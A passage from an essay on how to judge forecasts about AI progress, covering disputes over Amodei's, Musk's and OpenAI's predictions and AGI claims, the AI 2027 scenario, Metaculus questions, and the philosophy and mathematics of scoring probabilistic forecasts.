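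Redwood Research read Amodei's forecast charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone, and still found it probably false. It thought AI wrote about 90 percent of the merged lines on only a minority of teams. Counting scripts that engineers run once would bring the company-wide share closer to 90 percent than to 50, but Redwood doubted that many listeners had understood the forecast to include them.

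It also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. "Three to six months" suggests that he thought four and a half months was about the most likely, and perhaps gave a 65 percent chance of success within six, which leaves 35 percent for what happened. A rival who had given the failure twice that probability, 70 percent, would have beaten him by one "bit", because each doubling of the probability counts as one bit. Redwood's author thought he himself would have beaten Amodei by slightly more than that. The 65 percent is a guess, however, because Amodei never gave a probability.

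John Gruber, who had marked the forecast for a check after one year and expected to laugh at it, was kinder. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei was wrong only in being "too facile", since AI may well have been generating 90 percent of new lines of code by 13 March 2026. But the deadline for 90 percent had passed six months earlier, and the forecast due when Gruber checked was for "essentially all" code.

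Some engineers had certainly reached the point where AI wrote all their code. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that AI wrote 70 to 90 percent of the code across the company.

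Amodei defended the forecast again in early 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. "That happened, at least at some places," he said, naming Anthropic and many users of its models. He called 90 percent of code lines "a very weak criterion" and complained that people thought he meant companies would no longer need 90 percent of their software engineers.

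Amodei's complaint about the engineers is fair. He had said in the original answer that programmers would still need to decide what an application should do and whether its design was secure, so critics who point to programmers still in work are testing a forecast he didn't make. "At least at some places" is a much weaker defence, because one small company whose staff let AI write nearly all their code would satisfy it, and such a company may well have existed before he spoke.

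Even Anthropic's official figure depends on which lines are counted. In a footnote, Anthropic says that its leaders' estimates of "90% or more" include scripts and experimental code, while the figure of more than 80 percent covers only merged lines that it can trace to Claude. Some of the remaining lines were not written by people either, but generated automatically by other software. If 82 of every 100 merged lines came from Claude, 9 from such software and 9 from people, Claude's share would be 82 percent of all merged lines, but 90 percent of those written by either Claude or a person (82 ÷ 91).

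Amodei could have prevented most of this dispute by writing in March 2025: "AI models will have written at least 90 percent of the lines merged into Anthropic's production code in the thirty days before 10 September 2025, excluding automatically generated files, by a count that Anthropic will publish." On the evidence available, that forecast would have failed, and so would the same forecast about Google or about all professional programmers. Amodei's main mistake was therefore to expect the change too soon, and he could avoid admitting it because he hadn't defined his terms.

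He was still right about the direction. Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic was in the low single digits before February 2025 and passed 80 percent within fifteen months. A sceptic who had said in March 2025 that the share would stay below 20 percent for years would have been much further off.

### AI smarter than any single human

On 8 April 2024, Elon Musk forecast an AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" in an interview on X with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted the forecast the next day in an open letter to Musk, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, took the deadline to be the end of 2025. But BusinessLIVE (2024) quoted another answer from the same interview, in which Musk defined artificial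 general intelligence (AGI) as AI "smarter than the smartest human" and expected it "probably next year, within two years". That would extend the deadline to April 2026.

The larger problem is the word "smarter", which could mean several things. If it means better at some mental task, machines qualified long ago, having beaten every human at arithmetic for decades and at chess since the 1990s. If it means better at every mental task, an AI system would have to surpass every living person at each one. It might also mean better overall than any one person. Because nobody is good at everything, a system could lose to the best mathematician at mathematics and to the best comedian at jokes, yet beat each of them across the whole range of tasks. "Any one human" probably meant something like this, but an overall comparison needs a list of tasks and a weight for each, and Musk gave neither.

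Marcus offered to bet against the forecast, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million. There is no sign that Musk accepted. If he had, the two sides would first have had to agree on what "smarter" meant. Marcus didn't try to bet on another part of Musk's answer, that the "sentient compute" of AI would exceed that of all humans within five years, saying he didn't understand it.

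At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Musk said that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of that year, or in 2027 at the latest. He probably would not have given a new date if he thought his earlier forecast had come true. In mid-2026, Anthropic still described "large performance gaps" between its models and people in choosing which goals to pursue. The earlier forecast was wrong on most readings of "smarter", apparently including Musk's own, although a defender could pick a set of exams on which a 2025 model outscored everybody.

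A better forecast would have named the tasks. Musk could have predicted that by 31 December 2025 a single AI system would outscore the best human entrant in at least eighteen of twenty listed competitions, from mathematics and programming to essay writing and business planning. Each competition's usual judges would mark the entries blind. The results would then have settled whether the forecast came true, even for people who object that winning competitions isn't the same as being smart.

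### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

In September 2026 the argument over AGI shifted from when it would arrive to whether it already had. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later see AGI's arrival as "about this model", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The company didn't officially call Astra AGI (Android Authority, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

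Since 2018, OpenAI's charter has defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is imperfect, because "most" could refer to hours, wages or kinds of job, and much valuable work is physical. But it suggests what evidence to gather. If users decide for themselves whether a model is AGI, each can apply a different standard, so a carpenter and a programmer could try the same model and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

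Brockman's main evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which an AI system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between steps and compresses long histories, so the model can reuse more of its earlier work.

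Someone comparing models from different companies would want the score from the harness used for all of them, but the score from the setup that suits Astra is the better one to quote for what it can do at its best. A forecaster who had predicted "at least 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" without naming a harness would now be right by one score and wrong by the other.

ARC Prize did not go nearly as far as Brockman. Greg Kamradt of the foundation wrote in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The foundation had found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. But it also said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. In the same article, the AI researcher Toby Walsh said that the benchmark measures "a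 very specific part of AGI" and that there may never be a single test for the whole.

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus did acknowledge, in his first reaction to the model, Astra, that several reports suggested "a genuine advance". The forum user gleem copied out that reaction in *On Progress Toward AGI*.

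*AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, criticized both men. It agreed that Huang's claim resembled marketing, but accused Marcus of replacing a definition he had helped write with a harder list of tasks from a bet he had made. Dan Hendrycks, Marcus and many co-authors wrote that definition in 2025, describing AGI as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided these abilities into ten equally weighted areas, such as memory, reasoning and mathematics, and gave GPT-5 an overall score of 57 percent.

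A team could test Astra in the same ten areas and publish a score. If the score were near 100 percent, Huang would be right under that definition. Marcus could still argue that the definition was too easy to meet, but everyone would then know that they were arguing about the definition. The two sides now agree about most of the test results but not about whether AGI has arrived, so the dispute comes mainly from vagueness. The facts don't refute "AGI has arrived" the way they refute Musk's date.

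### OpenAI's research intern

A forecast with a clear deadline and a definition can still be hard to check if the same party writes the definition, takes the measurements and announces the result. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had an internal goal of "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026", which would run on hundreds of thousands of AI chips. He gave March 2028 as the date for "a true automated AI researcher", and admitted that OpenAI might fail completely.

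On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building a research intern. It described the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to step in.

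Whether that counts against OpenAI depends on what an intern is. Human interns are still interns when a supervisor corrects them, but answering one question is much less help than redesigning the experiment. Altman's announcement gave no success rate and no limit on the help, so a sceptic has no agreed standard for judging the results.

OpenAI could have had an outside evaluator draw 100 tasks from the company's research plans, each needing two to five days of a skilled researcher's time. The company could have promised that the system would complete 70 of them with at most an hour of human help per task. The evaluator would also need to judge the results, since OpenAI has an interest in them. The company may have met a standard like this, but outsiders can't tell. Altman's goal is therefore a forecast that nobody has shown to be wrong, and outsiders could not easily have done so.

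### How a precise question can age

Metaculus, a website where people forecast the answers to questions with written rules, has tried since 2020 to avoid such arguments. One of its best-known questions asks when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to pass four tests:

- It must reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a human in conversation, of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize.
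- It must score at least 90 percent on a hard set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to.
- It must match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data.
- It must learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

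To exclude bundles of four specialised programs, the rules also require the system to be unified, for instance by being able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem. In 2020 this looked like a sensible test of general ability, because a machine that could chat, reason about everyday situations, do school mathematics and learn a difficult game seemed certain to be capable of much else.

AI developed unevenly, and some of the tests have become hard to carry out. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, so no one can enter a system for its silver prize. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, well above the level required, but companies now train models on so much text that outsiders can't check whether it included fewer than ten SAT papers. Companies whose models already write most of their code also have little reason to test them on a video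 game from 1984.

As of 26 July 2026, the Metaculus community estimated that weakly general AI would arrive in August 2028. Six weeks later, the president of OpenAI thought that full AGI had arrived. Forecasters may have doubted that current models could explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, as the question requires, but they also had to guess when somebody would try and whether the administrators would accept a substitute for the Loebner contest. The estimated date therefore depends partly on what companies choose to test and how administrators apply the criteria.

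The Metaculus forecast for the harder question, about the first "general AI system", was October 2032. To qualify, the system must be able to assemble a detailed model car, among other things, which requires robotics. A reader who looks up "when Metaculus expects AGI" could therefore find two dates four years apart, each correct for its own question.

The weakly general question is still better than "AGI has arrived", because people who disagree about the meaning of intelligence can agree that the question has resolved if a system passes the four tests. They may no longer care much about the answer, though, because people's reasons for asking keep changing.

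### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and then transform the world. It contains many specific predictions about benchmark scores, company revenue and what AI agents can do. In early 2026, its publisher, the AI Futures Project, graded the predictions for 2025. The group concluded that progress on quantitative measures had run at very roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

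A pace of 100 percent means events happen on the story's schedule, and 50 percent means they take twice as long. Each prediction has its own pace, and the overall figure depends on how the grader combines them. In an average, a company's faster-than-expected revenue growth can hide the fact that a benchmark has barely moved.

Even a single prediction can yield several figures for the pace of progress. *AI 2027* expected AI agents in "mid-2025" to score 65 percent on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. It compared this with the 38 percent that OpenAI's agent Operator had scored on its release in January 2025. Anthropic reported 66.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, on a corrected edition of the test. If that counts as reaching the target, the pace still depends on the start date chosen and on which day "mid-2025" ended.

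| Clock starts | "Mid-2025" ends 30 June | "Mid-2025" ends 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's release, 23 January 2025 | 52% | 72% |
| Scenario's publication, 3 April 2025 | 37% | 64% |

Each percentage is the number of days the scenario allowed divided by the number that passed. For example, the scenario came out 88 days before the end of June and 235 days before Anthropic's announcement, and 88 ÷ 235 is 37 percent. A critic could quote 37 percent and a supporter 72 percent, and both figures would be arithmetically correct.

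These differences grow when someone uses the pace to predict later events. In the scenario, an AI system outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. At 72 percent of the scenario's pace, that system would arrive around the end of 2027. At 65 percent it would arrive in about March 2028, and at 37 percent in the middle of 2030. The calculation assumes a constant pace, but in the scenario progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

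The OSWorld prediction was late under all four choices, so it was wrong, and vague wording doesn't excuse that. It remains unclear how late it was and how much to discount the rest of the scenario as a result. Its authors deserve credit for making numerical predictions that others could compare with results, and for publishing a grade lower than the one they had aimed for.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

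In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Musk had apparently ignored a similar offer. Marcus and Brundage agreed on a list of ten tasks and a deadline of the end of 2027. If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by then, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

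The stakes also imply a probability. Brundage stands to lose ten times as much as Marcus, so on money alone he should accept the bet only if he puts his chance of winning above ten in eleven, or about 91 percent. People may accept worse odds for publicity or a good cause, but the stakes are still a better guide to his confidence than "probably" is to Musk's.

Several tasks are fairly easy to check, such as writing legal briefs without inventing any cases, turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can verify, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. Three others are much vaguer. With little or no human help, AI must write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

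Brundage needs eight tasks to win, and the list has only seven besides those three, so he needs at least one of them. The outcome may depend on whether a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar, which people argue about every year even when judging screenplays written by humans. Forrester has a point that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, but that was a reason for Brundage to refuse the bet and doesn't make the list unclear.

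Marcus and Brundage left a panel of judges to resolve the remaining vagueness. The judges may have to make up a standard for "Oscar-caliber" in 2028 that neither man had in mind in 2024. But both agreed in advance to accept the panel's decision, so neither can win by redefining the term himself.

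## What one outcome can show about a stated probability

Suppose Elon Musk and his critics had appointed judges, as Marcus and Brundage did, to decide in 2045 whether AI had turned out well. After the ruling, they would agree about what had happened, but, as with the forecast of a Mars landing, they could still disagree about whose probability was right.

### Popper's problem

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must rule out something observable. For example, one black swan refutes "All swans are white." Probabilities were a serious difficulty for this view. Gillies (1995), in *Popper's Contribution to the Philosophy of Probability*, found that about 250 of the 450 pages of Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* deal with probability.

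A probability strictly between 0 and 100 percent doesn't rule out any result. If a meteorologist gives an 80 percent chance of rain, both a wet day and a dry day are consistent with her forecast. Even if she gives 80 percent on a hundred independent days and all of them stay dry, the probability of that result is about 1 in 10<sup>70</sup>, which is still not zero. Her forecasts also imply that such a run will almost certainly occur if the series goes on for long enough. Popper pointed out that a defender can always explain away a strange run as a small part of a much longer and more normal series.

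Popper also saw that this defence could explain anything. Someone could claim that particles move entirely at random, and that we happen to live during a stretch in which they seem to obey the law of gravity. The probability of such a stretch is tiny, but one would almost certainly occur in a long enough history of the universe. Popper called this speculation metaphysical, because no observation could count against it.

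His solution was for scientists to agree, as a matter of method, to treat extremely improbable results as if the hypothesis ruled them out, and never to explain a reproducible effect as a series of accidents. All the molecules of a gas could, by chance, move into one half of their container. A physicist who saw this once couldn't make it happen again, so she would never know whether she had made a mistake. If she could produce the effect at will, she should reject the probabilities that made it so unlikely.

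Popper didn't name a probability below which a result counts as ruled out. The exact limit hardly matters in the physics he had in mind, because a gas contains so many molecules that almost any measurement either agrees closely with the hypothesis or is extremely improbable under it. Forecasters who answer ten or twenty questions get many results between these extremes, so the choice of limit matters a great deal for them.

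### Gillies's falsifying rule

The philosopher Donald Gillies developed Popper's decision into a "falsifying rule" for probability statements. Before looking at the evidence, a scientist picks a set of results that would be very improbable if the hypothesis were true. If the actual result is in that set, she treats the hypothesis as refuted. Statisticians often limit the set's total probability under the hypothesis to 5 percent, so they wrongly reject a true hypothesis at most one time in twenty.

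The difficulty is in choosing which set of results should count as a refutation. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) traces the idea to the statistician Ronald Fisher as well as to Gillies, and reports the statistician Jerzy Neyman's objection that many different sets of results are improbable enough to qualify. If someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times, the most likely number of heads is 500, but the probability of getting exactly 500 is only 2.5 percent. A rule could therefore stay within the 5 percent limit and still absurdly treat exactly 500 heads as refuting the claim that the coin is fair.

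Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed choosing the results that are most probable if the hypothesis is false. That excludes the absurd rule, but it doesn't always single out one rule. For example, the best test for detecting a coin that favours heads is poor at detecting one that favours tails. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* concludes that any rule for when an event refutes a statistical hypothesis is partly arbitrary.

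Under Musk's forecast, a good outcome has a probability of 80 percent and a bad one 20 percent, so neither is close to the 5 percent limit needed to refute it. If his critics raised the limit to 20 percent, a bad outcome would refute the forecast, but the same rule would reject one in five forecasts of 80 percent even if every stated probability was correct. Popper's test doesn't apply either, because nobody can rerun the twenty-first century to see whether the result is reproducible.

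More extreme forecasts are easier to refute. Under a 5 percent limit, a single outcome can count against any forecast above 95 percent or below 5 percent. Yudkowsky's "more than 95 percent" for doom would qualify if he defined doom and set a deadline. If the deadline passed without doom, he could still say that humanity had been lucky, but he would have given that outcome less than a 5 percent chance.

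Several forecasts together can refute even a stated probability of 80 percent. If a forecaster gives 80 percent to two independent events and neither happens, that result had a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, which is below the limit. Showing that 80 percent is too low takes many more forecasts. Thirteen successes in a row have a probability of 5.5 percent, so the critic needs a fourteenth, which lowers it to 4.4 percent.

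*On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* also proposes a criterion for falsifiability. Roughly, for any limit on the risk of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis, there must be a test that respects the limit and, if the hypothesis is false, becomes ever more certain to reject it as the sample grows. "This coin is fair" meets the criterion because people can keep tossing the coin, but the claim that AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well doesn't, because the sample can never grow beyond one.

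### What would make the number wrong

Popper and Gillies assume that a probability describes something in the world, so it can be false just as a claim about a planet's mass can be. Other philosophers deny this. To say that Musk's 80 percent is wrong, we first need to know what the number is about, and there are three main views.

On the frequency view, a probability is the share of cases in a long series in which something happens. An 80 percent chance of rain is wrong if it rains on only 60 percent of a long series of similar days. The mathematician Richard von Mises, the view's best-known defender, thought that the probability of a single event had no meaning. Musk's 80 percent isn't wrong on this view, because he hasn't named a series to compare it with. He could name one, such as all inventions that changed the economy, but his critics could name another with a different frequency.

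Popper came to prefer the propensity view, on which a probability is a tendency of a physical set-up. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought these tendencies existed independently of anybody's mind. A loaded die has a tendency to land on six even if people throw it once and then melt it down. If the same is true of history, the world of 2025 had a tendency of some strength towards a good outcome, and Musk was wrong if its strength was 60 percent, even though no one could detect the error from the outcome.

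Gillies's version of the propensity view avoids undetectable errors by applying only to conditions that people can repeat. *A critique of empiricist propensity theories* describes it as the most accomplished theory of its kind, one that aims to make probability statements directly testable by experiment. The paper also argues that the theory faces a version of Humphreys' paradox, which arises because probability theory lets people reason backwards, for instance from a broken part to the probability that a particular machine made it, although the part has no tendency to bring about its own past. Because the theory excludes unique events in order to be testable, it doesn't supply an objective probability for how AI will turn out.

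On the subjective view, a probability is a person's credence, or degree of belief. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, set out this view in a 1926 paper, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it independently soon after. Both connected credences with betting. Someone whose credence in a good outcome is 80 percent regards $80 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the outcome is good.

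Musk could still make a mistake by stating a number that isn't his real credence. His credences could also be incoherent, meaning that they break the rules of probability. Suppose he would pay $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if the future is good, $20 for one that pays $100 if AI annihilates humanity, and $5 for one that pays $100 if an oppressive AI rules over the survivors. If only one of these futures can happen, he would pay $105 for tickets that return at most $100, so he would lose at least $5. He could also fail to revise his credences properly when he learns something new. *Probabilification* (1998) explains that followers of Ramsey allow people to start from their own probabilities but expect them to revise these by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence.

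None of these mistakes depends on the outcome. If Musk is sincere, coherent and responsive to evidence, a bad outcome doesn't show that his credence was wrong. A rival who says 20 percent could be just as blameless. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped to find a logic that would determine which probabilities everybody should start from, but *Probabilification* reports that he could not single out one set as correct.

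A long record of outcomes can still count against subjective probabilities as strongly as against a physicist's predictions. A forecaster who gives 80 percent to each of a thousand independent events is also committed to being almost certain that between 700 and 900 of them will occur. If only 500 do, something has happened that she considered practically impossible. The subtitle of the statistician Philip Dawid's paper *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* is "A Bayes–de Finetti–Popper–Borel Synthesis", and de Finetti and Popper can agree about this example.

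### Scoring a forecast

A critic can grade a stated probability without being able to prove it wrong. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if the event occurs, and 0.8², or 0.64, if it doesn't.

Squaring the difference gives the forecaster a reason to be honest. Suppose her credence is *p* and she reports *r*. By her own lights, she has a probability *p* of scoring (1 − *r*)² and a probability 1 − *p* of scoring *r*². Her expected score is therefore:

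*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*pr* + *p* = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Her report doesn't affect *p*(1 − *p*). The other term, (*r* − *p*)², is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise. She therefore expects the best score when she reports what she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. With a credence of 80 percent, she expects 0.16 if she says 80 percent and 0.1825 if she exaggerates to 95 percent.

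Some reasonable-looking formulas are not proper. One example is a penalty equal to the difference between forecast and result, without the square. A forecaster who believed an event was 80 percent likely would expect a penalty of 0.32 if she said 80 percent. If she said 100 percent, she would expect only 0.2, because her penalty would be 0 four times out of five and 1 the other time. Under this rule, anyone who believed an event was more than 50 percent likely would minimize their expected penalty by saying 100 percent.

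The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, is also proper. Scores are zero or negative, and higher ones are better. Logarithms to base 2 give a score in bits, the unit that Redwood Research used to measure how much Amodei's missed forecast should count against him. The slope of the expected score has the same sign as *p* − *r*, so the forecaster raises her expected score by moving her report toward her credence.

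| Forecast | Brier, event occurs | Brier, event doesn't occur | Log score, event occurs | Log score, event doesn't occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | −2.32 | −0.32 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.32 | −2.32 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | −0.07 | −4.32 |

The Brier and log rules penalize extreme mistakes differently. Someone who gives 100 percent to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 1, which a good record elsewhere can outweigh. Her log score is minus infinity, and her average stays there however well she does later.

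If AI turns out well, the forecaster who said 95 percent beats Musk on both rules, and Musk beats the one who said 20. But even if 80 percent was the right number, the person who said 95 would still have an 80 percent chance of beating Musk. Her average score would be worse than his only because she would score so much worse when AI turned out badly. A proper rule gives the right probability the best score on average, but it doesn't guarantee that the best forecaster will win on a single question, or even be likely to win.

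### How a platform's rules can reward a false number

Forecasting websites usually have to adapt the formula for scoring a single forecast, because people join questions late and change their minds. These changes can make a proper scoring rule improper. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this fault in the scoring rule then used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The site averaged a forecaster's Brier scores over the days a question was open. But many questions close early if the event happens, which changes how much the early forecasts count.

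In their example, an event has a 10 percent chance of happening at the end of two weeks. If it happens, the question closes at once, and the forecasts from those two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, the question stays open for the rest of the year, during which the forecaster can safely say 0 percent. Her first two weeks are then only 2 of 52, so even a bad forecast from that period costs her little. If she reports *r* during those weeks, her expected score is:

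0.1(1 − *r*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *r*²

The expression is lowest when *r* is about 74 percent. A forecaster who believed the probability was 10 percent would therefore have expected to score best by reporting 74 percent. Many questions about AI have the same structure, such as whether a company will announce a particular result before the end of next year. An outsider who assumed that the early forecasts on such a question were sincere could badly misjudge what the forecasters believed.

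### The likelihood ratio

The difference between two people's log scores has a meaning of its own. A likelihood ratio is the probability that one hypothesis gives to the evidence, divided by the probability that another gives to it. If AI turns out well, Musk gave that outcome 0.8 and a rival who said 20 percent gave it 0.2, so the likelihood ratio is 4 to 1 in Musk's favour. His log score beats hers by −0.32 − (−2.32), which is 2 bits, and 2 is the logarithm of 4 to base 2. The result is general, because subtracting two logarithms gives the logarithm of the ratio:

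log 0.8 − log 0.2 = log (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = log 4

A listener can use the ratio to revise her opinion. If she had thought the two numbers equally credible beforehand, she should now favour 80 percent over 20 by 4 to 1. If she had favoured 20 percent by 4 to 1, she should now be undecided. A good outcome is weaker evidence when the two numbers are closer together. It would favour 80 percent over 60 by only 1.33 to 1, and 95 percent over 80 by only 1.19 to 1, but a bad outcome would favour 80 percent over 95 by 4 to 1.

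One event can therefore tell us something about a probability, despite claims that it can't. Tegmark put doom above 90 percent and Ball put it below 0.1 percent. If they agreed on a definition and a date, and doom hadn't come by then, the outcome would favour 0.1 percent over 90 percent by about 10 to 1 (0.999 ÷ 0.1). Against Yudkowsky's 95 percent, the ratio would be about 20 to 1. A single outcome is good evidence for choosing between people who are nearly certain of opposite things, but poor evidence for choosing between Musk's 80 percent and the 75 percent that Amodei gives for things going really well.

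*Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019) objects that comparing likelihoods doesn't control how often people reach wrong conclusions. If people can invent a hypothesis after seeing a result, they can always find one that fits it perfectly. The paper gives the example of a Texan who shoots at a wall and then draws a target around the bullet holes. Similarly, after a good outcome, a commentator can say that success was always inevitable, and her 100 percent will fit the result better than Musk's 80 percent.

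Writing down both numbers in advance prevents this. Suppose the right number is 80 percent and a rival has committed to 90. The likelihood ratio in her favour is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 when an event occurs and 0.1 ÷ 0.2 when it doesn't. Its average is 0.8 × (0.9 ÷ 0.8) + 0.2 × (0.1 ÷ 0.2) = 1. The average is also 1 for any fixed number of independent questions. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can't reach 20 more than one time in twenty. The chance of 20 to 1 evidence for the wrong number is therefore at most 5 percent, provided nobody chose the number after seeing the results.

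### How many questions it takes

Twenty to one is a useful standard for deciding between two forecasters, although someone with a strong prior opinion might demand more. The expected number of questions needed to reach it depends on how far apart the forecasters' probabilities are. Suppose the questions are independent and the true probability is always 80 percent, with one forecaster always saying 80 percent and the other always saying 90.

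When an event occurs, the evidence favours 90 percent over 80 percent by log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.8), or 0.17 bits. When it doesn't, the evidence favours 80 percent by log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.1), or 1 bit. The event doesn't occur on a fifth of the questions, so the average gain for 80 percent is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.17, or about 0.064 bits per question. Evidence of 20 to 1 is 4.32 bits, so reaching it takes 4.32 ÷ 0.064, or about 67, questions on average.

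| Rival's forecast | Questions for expected evidence of 20 to 1, if 80% is right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 95% | 21 |
| 60% | 33 |
| 90% | 67 |
| 85% | about 330 |

These figures are averages, and an actual contest could turn out quite differently. Over 67 questions, the forecaster who says 80 percent expects about 13 events not to occur. If nine or fewer fail to occur, the evidence favours her rival, which happens in about 11 percent of such contests even though 80 percent is right. In a little under half of all such contests, the evidence favours the right number by 20 to 1 or more.

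Forecasts of rare disasters need a separate calculation because the usual evidence is that nothing happened. Each time the disaster fails to occur, the evidence favours Ball's 0.1 percent over 10 percent, the lower limit of Hubinger's estimate, by 0.999 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11 to 1. It takes about 29 non-events in a row to reach 20 to 1. A single disaster would favour 10 percent by 100 to 1, more than reversing the result of all 29.

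Hubinger's 10 percent covers a decade, so 29 non-events would take 290 years if each decade were a fresh trial with the same risk. Dividing the decade into shorter periods doesn't speed this up. A 10 percent risk over ten years is about 1.05 percent a year if it's constant. Each safe year then favours Ball's number only slightly, and ten of them together still favour it by only 1.11 to 1.

### One future and a record on other questions

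There will be only one AI future, far short of the 67 cases needed to distinguish an 80 percent probability from a 90 percent one. Sixty-seven forecasts from Musk about the future of AI would not solve this, because they would not be independent. If he gave an 80 percent probability to each of 67 statements about AI making people healthier, richer or freer by 2045, a single catastrophe could make all of them false at once, and the 67 failures would then amount to one piece of evidence.

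Forecasters can build a longer record by answering questions about other subjects. A political forecaster, for example, can give 80 percent to an election result, a court ruling and a trade agreement. The record can test whether the forecaster's 80 percents are reliable in general, but not whether 80 percent was right for any one event. Such a record would help in judging Musk's 80 percent only if skill at forecasting other subjects also applies to the long-run future of AI.

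Good overall calibration can hide poor calibration in particular subjects. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent probability to each of 50 events in politics and 50 in AI, and 48 of the political events occur but only 32 of the AI events do. In total, 80 of the 100 events occur, so she looks perfectly calibrated. But she was too cautious about politics, where 96 percent of the events occurred, and too confident about AI, where 64 percent did. A listener who trusted her next AI forecast because of her overall record would be misled.

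Even a record made up entirely of AI forecasts may not show how reliable someone is on a different question about AI. Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by about the end of 2025 failed on most readings, which is a reason to doubt his dates. It is much weaker evidence about whether he overestimates the chance of a good outcome. Someone could be consistently wrong about when a technology will arrive and have sound judgment about what people will do with it, or the reverse.

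Critics should also check which questions a forecaster chose to answer. Sempere and Lawsen proved that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better) should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability is between 20 and 80 percent, even if she knows that probability exactly. If the true probability is 50 percent, for example, the correct forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. She can protect her average by answering only questions whose outcomes are nearly certain. Two forecasters' scores are therefore comparable only if both answered the same questions, and an excellent average on easy questions is weak evidence that a forecaster will do well on a hard one.

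## Outcomes that arrive too late or leave no one to judge

Even a forecaster with a long record on comparable questions can give a probability that nobody will ever score. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, held experts accountable by having them define an outcome objectively, set a deadline and wait. The columnist Tim Harford wrote in the Financial Times in September 2026 that waiting "is not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" if the outcome is the death of all humans.

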